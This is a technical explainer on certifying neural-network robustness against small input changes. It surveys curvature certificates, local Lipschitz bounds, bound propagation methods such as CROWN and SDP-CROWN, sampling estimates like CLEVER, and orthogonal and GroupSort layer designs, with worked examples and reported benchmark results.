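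are algebraically independent, so that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. For example, *Joint distribution of leftmost digits in positional notation and Schanuels's conjecture* (2026) derives from it that no such equation connects the logarithms of different primes, such as ln 2 and ln 3. Roughly speaking, the conjecture rules out unexpected coincidences between numbers and their exponentials. Such coincidences are what make it hard to recognise a margin of exactly zero.

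Schanuel's conjecture was still unproved in autumn 2026. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* described a positive answer to Tarski's problem as a conjecture, and in October, *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* assumed Schanuel's conjecture to prove results about graph neural networks. It is therefore unknown whether exact verification is possible even in principle for deep sigmoid networks, whereas for ReLU networks it is possible but NP-complete.

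### Allowing a small error

The difficulty disappears if the verifier may be wrong by a small amount. Let f be a rival class's score minus the top class's score, so that the decision changes when f reaches 0. A verifier with tolerance ε must flag the input if f can reach 0 and must certify it if f stays below −ε. If the maximum of f is in between, either answer is acceptable. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that analysing the range of a network's output with such a tolerance is NP-complete for any Lipschitz activation.

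A proposed counterexample is now easy to check because the Lipschitz constant L limits the effect of rounding. If f reaches 0 at some input, rounding that input changes f by at most L times the size of the rounding, so f stays above −ε/2 when enough digits are kept. The number of digits needed grows only with log(L/ε), so even a very loose product bound on L is good enough. A computer can then run the network on the rounded input to similar precision and confirm that f comes within ε of 0. Finding such an input, or proving that none exists, is still NP-hard.

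A certificate can still be sound despite the tolerance if the verifier treats every alarm as "not certified". The only drawback is that the verifier may fail to certify inputs whose smallest margin in the ball is between 0 and ε.

Practical tools also avoid the exact problem. Verisig, built by Ivanov and colleagues, relies on the sigmoid being a solution of the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). It turns each layer into a set of differential equations and passes them to existing software that computes guaranteed bounds on the solutions. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on a controller with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units for Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They proved that from any starting position between −0.59 and −0.40, the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90. They split this range into 12 slices,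 and each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed for positions between −0.60 and −0.59, and a run from −0.60 scored only 88.

### Certificates from curvature

A sigmoid network's slope cannot change abruptly, and a curvature certificate makes use of this. Let m be the gap between two scores at x, let g be the Euclidean length of its gradient there, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for the gradient:

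‖∇m(y) − ∇m(x)‖₂ ≤ K‖y − x‖₂ for every input y.

At distance t from x, the slope is at most g + Kt. Adding this up along a straight path of length r shows that the gap falls by at most gr + Kr²/2. The gap therefore stays positive up to the distance at which this expression equals m, which is

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

Entesari and colleagues proved this formula for general ℓp norms. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest r over all rival classes.

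The second derivative of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. For the unit σ(10x) − 1/2, differentiating twice multiplies this bound by 10², so K is 9.6. At x = 1 the formula gives a radius of 0.32. This is larger than the global slope certificate's 0.2 because the formula uses the slope at x, which is almost zero. The local slope certificate gives a still larger radius of 0.745.

The curvature radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius m/L whenever

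K ≤ 2L(L − g)/m.

This follows from a condition that Entesari and colleagues derived. In the example, the right-hand side is 25, well above 9.6. The condition is easiest to meet when the network is much flatter at x than at its steepest point, which happens when units are saturated.

ReLU networks have no finite K, because a ReLU unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. Smoothing the jump helps only if the result is not too close to ReLU. The function ln(1 + e^(βt))/β approaches ReLU as β increases, but its largest curvature is β/4, which grows without limit. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead find a quadratic function that always lies below the gap.

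### Bounding the curvature of a trained network

With one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives of the gap is

W₁ᵀ diag(vᵢ σ″(zᵢ)) W₁,

where zᵢ is the input to hidden unit i and vᵢ is the difference between that unit's weights to the two scores. Only σ″(zᵢ) depends on the network's input. Singla and Feizi replace each of these terms with its most extreme possible value and compute the largest eigenvalue of the result.

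Depth brings back the problem of multiplying layer norms. If the first part of a network has Lipschitz constant L₁ and curvature K₁, and the second part has L₂ and K₂, then Entesari and colleagues show that the curvature of the whole is at most

L₂K₁ + K₂L₁².

The curvature bound contains the square of the early layers' Lipschitz bound, so a loose Lipschitz bound makes the curvature bound even looser. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the curvature bound is the sum of the layers' curvature constants.

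Singla and Feizi compared curvature certificates with CROWN, a bound propagation method that uses limits on the slope of each unit. They trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer on MNIST, either normally or with a penalty on the curvature bound. The last column gives the share of correctly classified test images with a curvature-certified ℓ2 radius above 0.5.

| Hidden layers | Training | Accuracy | Mean CROWN radius | Mean curvature radius | Radius above 0.5 |
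|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 98.37% | 0.284 | 0.485 | 54.17% |
| 1 | penalised | 98.08% | 0.325 | 0.847 | 83.53% |
| 3 | ordinary | 98.39% | 0.195 | 0.0045 | 0.00% |
| 3 | penalised | 97.41% | 0.406 | 1.053 | 89.61% |

For the ordinary network with three hidden layers, the curvature certificate's radius was too small to be useful, and CROWN's was 43 times larger. The penalty made the curvature certificate's radius the larger of the two but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. These radii only cover changes from the predicted class to the runner-up, so the radius for all ten classes could be smaller.

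The same study suggests that saturation helps less in a trained network than in the one-unit example. For networks with one hidden layer, the researchers also bounded the curvature only within a ball around each image, where saturated units contribute little. This raised the mean radius from 0.50 to 0.58 with ordinary training, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 with the curvature penalty. For deeper networks, a simple local bound brought no significant improvement.

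### Exact distances and guaranteed attacks

Curvature bounds sometimes reveal the exact distance to the boundary. Instead of using the closed formula, Singla and Feizi search for the point y that minimises

½‖y − x‖² + η·m(y)

for a chosen multiplier η. The first term curves upwards at a rate of 1 in every direction. As long as η is small enough that the second term cannot curve downwards faster than that, the sum is convex and a standard algorithm can find its minimum. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, where m(y) = 0, no other boundary point can be closer to x.

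With the curvature penalty, the method found the exact distance to the boundary with the runner-up class for 44% of MNIST images with one hidden layer, 23% with two and 20% with three. Without the penalty, it did so for only 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%. The method is not guaranteed to succeed on any particular image, so these results do not settle whether exact verification is decidable.

Curvature can also prove that an adversarial example exists. Moving against the gradient reduces the gap by at least gr − Kr²/2. If g² ≥ 2Km, the gap is therefore certain to reach zero within a distance of

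(g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K.

This guarantee is unavailable at saturated inputs like x = 1 in the example, where g is far too small.

Entesari and colleagues applied both guarantees to a six-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty. The network classified 56.19% of test images correctly. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the curvature certificate certified 47.16% of the test images, and the guaranteed attacks showed that true robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. The PGD attack lowered that limit to 48.46%, only 1.3 percentage points above the certified accuracy.

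## What is gained by bounding the slope only near one input?

Inside a small ball around one image, many ReLU units stay on or stay off, and each sigmoid unit covers only a short stretch of its curve. A bound that uses this information can be much smaller than a global one, but the advantage shrinks as the ball grows.

### From a ball of inputs to a range of slopes

Fast methods for bounding a local Lipschitz constant share a three-step plan.

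1. Bound the input to every unit over the ball. A first-layer unit that receives w·x + b can move by at most R‖w‖ from its value at the centre, where R is the ball's radius and ‖w‖ is the dual norm. Bound propagation carries such limits through the later layers.
2. Turn each range of inputs into a range of slopes. If a ReLU unit's input is always positive, its slope is 1, and if it is always negative, its slope is 0. If the range includes zero, the unit is undecided and its slope may be anything from 0 to 1.
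3. Bound the slope matrix J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} … D₁W₁, given only the range of each diagonal entry in the matrices Dᵢ.

A sigmoid unit's slope is between 0.018 and 0.105 for inputs between 2 and 4. For inputs between −1 and 3, a range that includes the steepest point, the slope is between 0.045 and 0.25.

With one hidden layer, the third step is a short calculation. Let sᵣ be the slope of hidden unit r, wᵣₖ its weight from input value k, and vᵣ its weight to the gap between two scores. The gap's slope along input k is

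Σᵣ vᵣ sᵣ wᵣₖ.

The largest possible value comes from using the upper end of sᵣ's range where vᵣwᵣₖ is positive and the lower end where it is negative. Swapping the ends gives the smallest value. Doing this for every k gives a limit on each entry of the gradient, and the dual norm of those limits bounds the Lipschitz constant. The calculation stays fast even when there are a huge number of activation patterns, because it doesn't list them. The bound has some slack, because the worst pattern for one gradient entry may differ from the worst pattern for another, and some patterns may never occur.

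### How the bound grows with the ball

Consider a network with one input and four ReLU units,

m(x) = −0.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 3) + ReLU(x + 4),

where the decision is the sign of m(x). At x = 0 all four units are on, their slopes cancel, and the margin is 1.5. Moving left, m stays flat until x = −1, falls by 1 by x = −2, stays flat until x = −3 and then falls again. It reaches zero at x = −3.5, so the true distance to the boundary is 3.5.

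| Radius of the ball | Undecided units | Possible slopes | Bound on the slope | True steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | −1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| above 4 | 4 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 1 |

Beyond a radius of 3, the bound is twice the true value. A slope of 2 would require the unit x + 2 to be on while x + 3 is off. This is impossible, but the method cannot rule it out because it bounds each unit separately. The bound still stays below the product bound of 4 at every radius.

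The local certificate, which divides the margin by the steepest slope in the ball, gives a radius of 1.5 here. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, improve on this by using a different bound at each distance. If S(t) bounds the slope inside the ball of radius t, the margin can fall by at most

∫₀ʳ S(t) dt

on the way to any point at distance r. In the example, the first unit of distance costs nothing and each further unit costs at most 1, so the margin of 1.5 lasts until r = 2.5. In practice, Zhang and colleagues divide the distance into 30 steps and use the bound at the end of each step, which keeps the result valid.

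### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

The simplest approach for deeper networks is to repeat the one-hidden-layer calculation. Weng and colleagues' method, Fast-Lip, bounds each entry of the product of the first few matrices, then multiplies those ranges by the next layer's slopes and weights, and so on. The table compares Fast-Lip with the product bound on MNIST networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. It also includes Fast-Lin, a method from the same paper that bounds the margin directly instead of its slope. Each figure is an average over 100 images, measured towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

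| Weight matrices | Norm | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ℓ∞ | 0.0026 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 |
| 3 | ℓ∞ | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 |
| 2 | ℓ2 | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 1.88 |
| 3 | ℓ2 | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 2.04 |

In ℓ∞, the radius Fast-Lip certifies is about ten times the product bound's for a network with two weight matrices and more than 150 times for one with three. The gain in ℓ2 is far smaller. Fast-Lip also weakens with depth. Adding one layer halves its ℓ∞ radius, even though the attack then needs a slightly larger perturbation to succeed. Fast-Lip took about a second per image on one processor core for the larger network.

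Much of this weakening comes from keeping only ranges between layers. Suppose two units are on throughout the ball and both have slope 1, and the next unit receives the first minus the second. The input to that next unit never changes, so the network's slope is 0. But if that last unit is undecided, working backwards from the output gives a slope between 0 and 1 with respect to the first unit, and between −1 and 0 with respect to the second. Adding these ranges gives −1 to 1, because they don't record that both slopes come from the same unit and so always cancel.

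RecurJac recovers some of this information. In the example, the two ranges are wide but their signs are known, and the sign determines which end of an earlier unit's slope range is the worst case. RecurJac fixes the slope at that end and merges the unit's incoming and outgoing weights into a single matrix, which leaves a network with one fewer layer to bound. Here the merged weight is 1 − 1 = 0, and the method returns the correct slope. It then applies the same step to the shorter network, using plain ranges only where the sign is unknown.

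Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, some trained normally and some on attacked images. RecurJac's certified ℓ∞ radii were 15% to 25% larger for networks with three weight matrices and 25% to 74% larger for those with four. The gain was greatest for the deeper network trained on attacked images, where RecurJac raised the average certified radius against a random target class from 0.053 to 0.086. That network was trained on attacks of size 0.3, so even the larger radius was less than a third of the size it was meant to withstand.

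RecurJac also works for sigmoid and tanh networks, whereas Fast-Lip relies on ReLU's on and off states. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 units per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one local constant, and Fast-Lip took 2.4. Starting the recursion from the input instead of the output sometimes gave slightly tighter results but took between one and five hours. As the ball around the input grew, all the local bounds levelled off at a global value orders of magnitude below the product bound.

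### How far these bounds are from the exact constant

Measuring the remaining slack requires the exact local constant. LipMIP, the solver by Jordan and Dimakis, computes it for small ReLU networks by writing the network and its slope calculation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each undecided unit gets one such variable. The slope calculation multiplies numbers by these variables, and once bound propagation has bounded the numbers, a few linear inequalities can express each multiplication. The solver then searches the combinations, discarding whole groups that cannot contain the steepest slope. If it stops early, its current upper limit is still a valid bound. Allowing the variables to take any value between 0 and 1 gives LipLP, which is faster but returns only an upper bound.

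Jordan and Dimakis ran the comparison on two kinds of network. The first had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and the region was an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. The second had ten inputs and was trained on artificial data, and the region was the whole unit hypercube.

| Method | Excess, MNIST ball | Time | Excess, whole hypercube | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
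| LipLP | 39% | 0.2 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | 114% | 21 s | 39% | 2.7 s |
| Product bound | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |

With an excess of 63%, Fast-Lip certifies about 61% of the radius that the exact local constant would, and it runs more than 30,000 times faster than LipMIP. Over the whole hypercube, Fast-Lip's excess is nearly 400%, and LipSDP, a global method, does much better. The two comparisons use different networks as well as different regions, and part of LipSDP's error on MNIST may come from converting its ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞. Still, the reversal fits the theory that unit-by-unit ranges are informative in a small ball but nearly useless in a large region, where tracking how units interact matters more.

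Exact values also show effects of training that loose bounds can hide. On an artificial dataset, Jordan and Dimakis found that a standard penalty on weight size produced a larger Lipschitz constant than training without one, while training on adversarial examples reduced it most. They also found that the absolute errors of the faster estimates grew during training.

The theorem behind LipMIP requires the region to be convex, a condition missing from its original statement, as Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*. The proof follows a straight line between two inputs, and that line must stay inside the region. Balls are convex, so robustness certificates are unaffected.

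### Combining local ranges with semidefinite programming

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines local slope limits with the matrix that ECLipsE passes from layer to layer, which records the directions the earlier layers have stretched. Before processing a new layer, the method uses this matrix to bound how fast each unit's input can change with the network's input. Multiplying that rate by the ball's radius bounds how far the unit's input can move from its value at the centre, and this range determines the limits on the unit's slope. These narrower limits replace the global ones, such as 0 to 1, in the layer's small semidefinite program. If every unit in a layer has a fixed slope throughout the ball, the layer is linear there, and the method merges it with the next one.

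One test used a 30-layer network with five inputs, 128 units per layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have a small positive slope instead of zero for negative inputs. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the ball's centre was only 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the bound from the most accurate version of the method fell by many orders of magnitude, with a sharp drop at a radius of 1/25, and approached the slope at the centre. No valid bound can be lower than that slope, so the bound became almost as tight as possible.

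The improvement was smaller on a trained classifier. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained to have small slopes, the local bounds certified an average ℓ2 radius 6.14 times larger than the product bound did.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses the ℓ2 norm. For ℓ∞, it cites a 2022 method by Shi and colleagues, which bounds local Lipschitz constants through bound propagation and can be combined with splitting the input region.

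### Bounding the margin without bounding the slope

A certificate only requires the margin to stay positive, so a method can skip the slope and use bound propagation on the margin itself. The main ingredient is a pair of straight lines that enclose ReLU. If an undecided unit's input y lies between l and u, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The method starts from the gap between two scores, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the previous layer's outputs, and repeating the step back to the input gives

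m(x + δ) ≥ g·δ + h

for every change δ in the ball. The right-hand side is smallest at h − R‖g‖, in the dual norm. If this is positive, no change in the ball can make that rival class win. Fast-Lin chooses α so that the two lines are parallel, while α-CROWN searches for the best α for each unit.

In the four-unit example, two units are undecided when R is between 2 and 3. Of these, only the unit x + 2 has a positive weight, so only its α is free. The linear lower bound equals 0.5 − α(R − 2) at the left end of the ball and α(R + 2) − R − 0.5 at the right end. Some α makes both values positive as long as R is below 1 + √3, or about 2.73. This is better than the 2.5 from adding up slope bounds, but short of the true 3.5.

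The MNIST results are consistent with this. Fast-Lin's radius exceeded Fast-Lip's in both norms in the table above, and the difference grew with depth. One reason is that a slope bound covers every pair of points in the ball, not just the pairs that include x. In ℓ1, however, Fast-Lip certified a larger average radius than Fast-Lin on the network with two weight matrices, 5.10 compared with 3.88. Replacing Fast-Lin's two fixed lines with a full linear program raised the ℓ∞ radius for that network from 0.0308 to only 0.0339, and increased the time from 0.16 to 21 seconds per image.

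### Why bound propagation struggles in ℓ2

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, explain a weakness of this approach when changes are measured by Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. Bound propagation gives each unit its own range, and together these ranges form a box. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius R in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·R from the centre. The lines are valid for the whole box, so they allow for changes up to √n times larger than the ball's radius.

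For a small case, take the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around zero. Its true minimum is −√2, or −1.41, when both inputs equal 1/√2. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is (xᵢ + 1)/2, and the function is at least

−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1.

On the disc, this bound can fall to −1.71. SDP-CROWN keeps the line's slopes but recalculates its constant term using the constraint x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The constant changes from −1 to −1/√2, and the minimum becomes exactly −1.41. With n inputs, the same correction shrinks the constant by a factor of √n.

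The corrected constant comes from a semidefinite relaxation, but computing it does not require solving a large semidefinite program. Chiu and colleagues derived a formula with one extra parameter per layer, which α-CROWN can tune along with its other parameters. They proved that the result is the best possible for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred on zero. For other centres and deeper networks, the evidence for the improvement is experimental.

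The tests used the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy for four of the nine networks. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation by splitting undecided units into cases and adding constraints.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Product bound | SDP-CROWN | After PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
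| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

The product bound, the crudest method in the comparison, beat α-CROWN on every network. On the large CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.2 seconds in total, whereas α-CROWN took 47 seconds per image and SDP-CROWN took 73. SDP-CROWN certified 16 percentage points more than the product bound on that network, and between 2.5 and 16.5 points more across all nine networks. LipSDP improved on the product bound by at most two points on the networks where it finished.

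This ranking depends on how the networks were trained. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to have a small product bound, the setting where that bound works best. On the ordinary MNIST networks that Weng and colleagues tested, Fast-Lin's ℓ2 radius was 1.6 times the product bound's with two weight matrices and 4.3 times with three.

On the small fully connected network, GCP-CROWN beat SDP-CROWN, and a full semidefinite relaxation of the verification problem reached 53%, almost matching the attack's 54%. The attack was therefore nearly exact on this network, and most of the gap between its result and SDP-CROWN's came from SDP-CROWN's certificate being loose. The full relaxation took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

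### CLEVER and the limits of sampling

Another way to avoid loose bounds is to sample slopes inside the ball and estimate the steepest one. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, computes gradients at random points in batches and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to estimate the limit of these maxima. Dividing the margin by this limit gives a robustness score. The method needs only gradients, so it can handle large image classifiers, but the score does not guarantee robustness.

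The average scores look reasonable on small networks. For the MNIST network with 20 hidden units and two weight matrices, Weng and colleagues report an average ℓ∞ score of 0.043, between the certified radius of 0.031 and the exact distance of 0.078 given earlier.

CLEVER's slope estimates are less reliable. In the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis, its estimate was 37% below the exact local constant on MNIST and 28% above it on the artificial data. An estimate that is 37% too low makes the radius 59% larger than the exact constant would justify. The radius may still be smaller than the true distance, because dividing by the steepest slope is conservative, but this isn't guaranteed for a particular image.

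Sampling fails badly when the steep part of a function is very narrow. Let

m(x) = 0.5 − 10⁶ · ReLU(x − 0.1) + 10⁶ · ReLU(x − 0.1 − 10⁻⁶).

The function is 0.5 up to x = 0.1, drops to −0.5 within a millionth of a unit, and is flat again afterwards. If we sample 50,000 slopes at random between −1 and 1, there is a probability of about 97.5% that every sample misses the drop and has slope zero. This suggests that the whole ball is safe, although the decision changes just beyond x = 0.1. The interval method shows that both units are off throughout the ball of radius 0.1 and certifies that radius, which is almost exactly the true distance to the decision change.

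In 2018, Ian Goodfellow argued that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the change needed to fool a network. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients reveal little about how its output changes over larger distances. It also misleads attacks that follow gradients, so CLEVER can fail in the same cases as the attacks it was meant to supplement. CLEVER's developers replied later that year with an extension for networks that first pass the input through a step without useful gradients. The extension replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps when the evaluator knows which step causes the masking, but the result is still an estimate.

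Sampled slopes give valid lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, since the constant cannot be smaller than a slope that occurs. Nazarov and colleagues search for large slopes more efficiently by dividing the region into parts and sampling more often where the slopes found so far are large or vary widely. With 50,000 samples and a limit of 60 seconds, their method could handle untrained networks with 11 hidden layers of 64 units, while LipMIP could handle three layers.

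## Which layers, activations and losses make a network certifiable?

Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network is hard, so much of the work on Lipschitz certificates goes into designing networks that are easy to bound. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified ℓ2 radius is at least the margin divided by √2. The difficulty is limiting the Lipschitz constant without shrinking the margins by the same factor.

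### Layers that preserve length

We can make any ReLU network 1-Lipschitz by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, a method called spectral normalisation. This sets the matrix's largest stretch to 1, but the matrix can still shrink other directions. Suppose a matrix leaves one direction unchanged and halves another. Ten such layers shrink a change along the second direction about a thousandfold. If two classes differ only along that direction, the margin between them almost disappears, although the Lipschitz bound is still 1.

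An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector, ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖. Rotations and reflections are examples. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound obtained by multiplying the layers' spectral norms is exact for the linear layers, and only the activations can make it loose.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that if a network's weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and its output has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, we can replace every weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. This restriction on the singular values therefore excludes none of these functions. They matter most here because the signed distance to a decision boundary, which gives an exact certificate, has a gradient of this kind.

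### How to keep a matrix orthogonal

An ordinary training step doesn't keep weight matrices orthogonal, because it changes every weight freely. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by whether they modify the loss, the formula that produces the weights, or the training step.

Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a suitable step size, one training step on this penalty alone is

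W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In practice there is time for only a few such steps between updates that pull the weights elsewhere, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so.

Parameterisation removes this competition. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weights. Let A = θ − θᵀ, which makes A skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). The Cayley transform

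W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is then orthogonal for every θ. If A is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 and −0.5 off the diagonal, W has 0.6 twice on the diagonal and 0.8 and −0.8 off it, which is a rotation by 53 degrees. The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is also orthogonal, and for the same A it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a cheaper formula,

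W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. V can have far fewer columns than W, which saves time and memory. A single block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer can represent only such reflections, but Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers performed as well as networks with less restricted layers.

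Other layers settle for a norm of at most 1. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) multiplies an unrestricted matrix P by a diagonal matrix D with entries

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

If the columns of P are perpendicular, D rescales each to length 1. The more the columns overlap, the smaller D's scaling factors become, which keeps the norm at or below 1 but shrinks some directions.

The convex potential layer (CPL) has a residual connection, meaning that it adds a correction to its own input:

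f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The residual layer x − (2/‖W‖₂²)Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz for every nonzero W. Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖₂²)WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Since WᵀDW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖₂², the Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so its spectral norm is at most 1.

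The third approach changes the training step. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the step

W ← W · exp(−(α/2)(WᵀG − GᵀW))

moves along that surface. The matrix in the exponent is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the new W.

### The trouble with convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. The positions overlap, so a kernel of length 1 does not by itself make the layer preserve length. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) multiplies a constant signal by 1.4 but shrinks a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to a fifth of its size.

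The Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies, can help make a convolution orthogonal. If the image's edges wrap around, the convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and the Cayley or BRO formula can make each of those matrices orthogonal. This takes considerable computation: Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) calculate in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that producing the weights of one Cayley layer takes on the order of s²c³ operations for images of s × s pixels with c channels (numbers per pixel). The calculation also needs complex numbers, which current training hardware handles less efficiently than real numbers.

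Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series directly to the image through repeated convolutions. It normally keeps five terms during training and twelve afterwards, so a trained network is still slow to run. Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 orthogonal matrices. It is slow to train, but the trained layer runs as fast as an ordinary convolution. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, also constructs its orthogonal convolutions directly in pixel space. Brau and colleagues know of no manifold training step that acts on a kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz.

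### Why ReLU wastes slope

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is 0 whenever a unit is off. The standard example of the damage is |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant. If we scale each matrix down to norm 1, the output becomes |x|/2, which halves the margin and therefore the certified radius.

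A ReLU network whose layers each have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot represent |x|, however large it is. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows this by adding up all the changes in a function's slope along the line, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends. This total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x| and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for the input x. Neither ReLU nor a layer with an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1 can increase the total, so the total for the network's output is at most 2.

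The restriction covers more activations in ℓ2. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* shows that a network with weight matrices of norm at most 1 and elementwise, nondecreasing, 1-Lipschitz activations must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. The result covers ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. In the paper's experiments, ReLU networks trained under a tight Lipschitz limit kept most of their units active, which preserved the gradient norm but left the networks close to linear.

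### Activations that keep the slope

The paper's remedy is an activation called GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Sorting only reorders the values, so a change too small to alter their order has the same norm after the activation as before it.

A network with one MaxMin layer can represent |x| exactly. The first layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine these into |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which equals the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

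The absolute value can also be the activation itself. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, apply it to a fraction β of the units and leave the rest unchanged. They prove that MaxMin amounts to rotating each pair of values by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. This follows from

max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2,

and the same formula with a minus sign before |x₁ − x₂| gives the minimum.

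ReLU loses no slope in the right kind of residual layer. With one input and W = 1, the convex potential layer computes

x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|.

The unit reverses the slope when it is on, and the residual connection passes the input through unchanged when it is off. With two inputs and W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer outputs (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)), which is MaxMin.

### What these networks can represent

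Ideally, a 1-Lipschitz network design can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that GroupSort networks can do so for functions with a single output, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses ℓ∞ norms and does not carry over immediately to ℓ2. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) measures distances between inputs in ℓ2, but it uses a mixed matrix norm that compares the Euclidean length of an input with the largest entry of the output. Most ℓ2 classifiers use orthogonal matrices instead.

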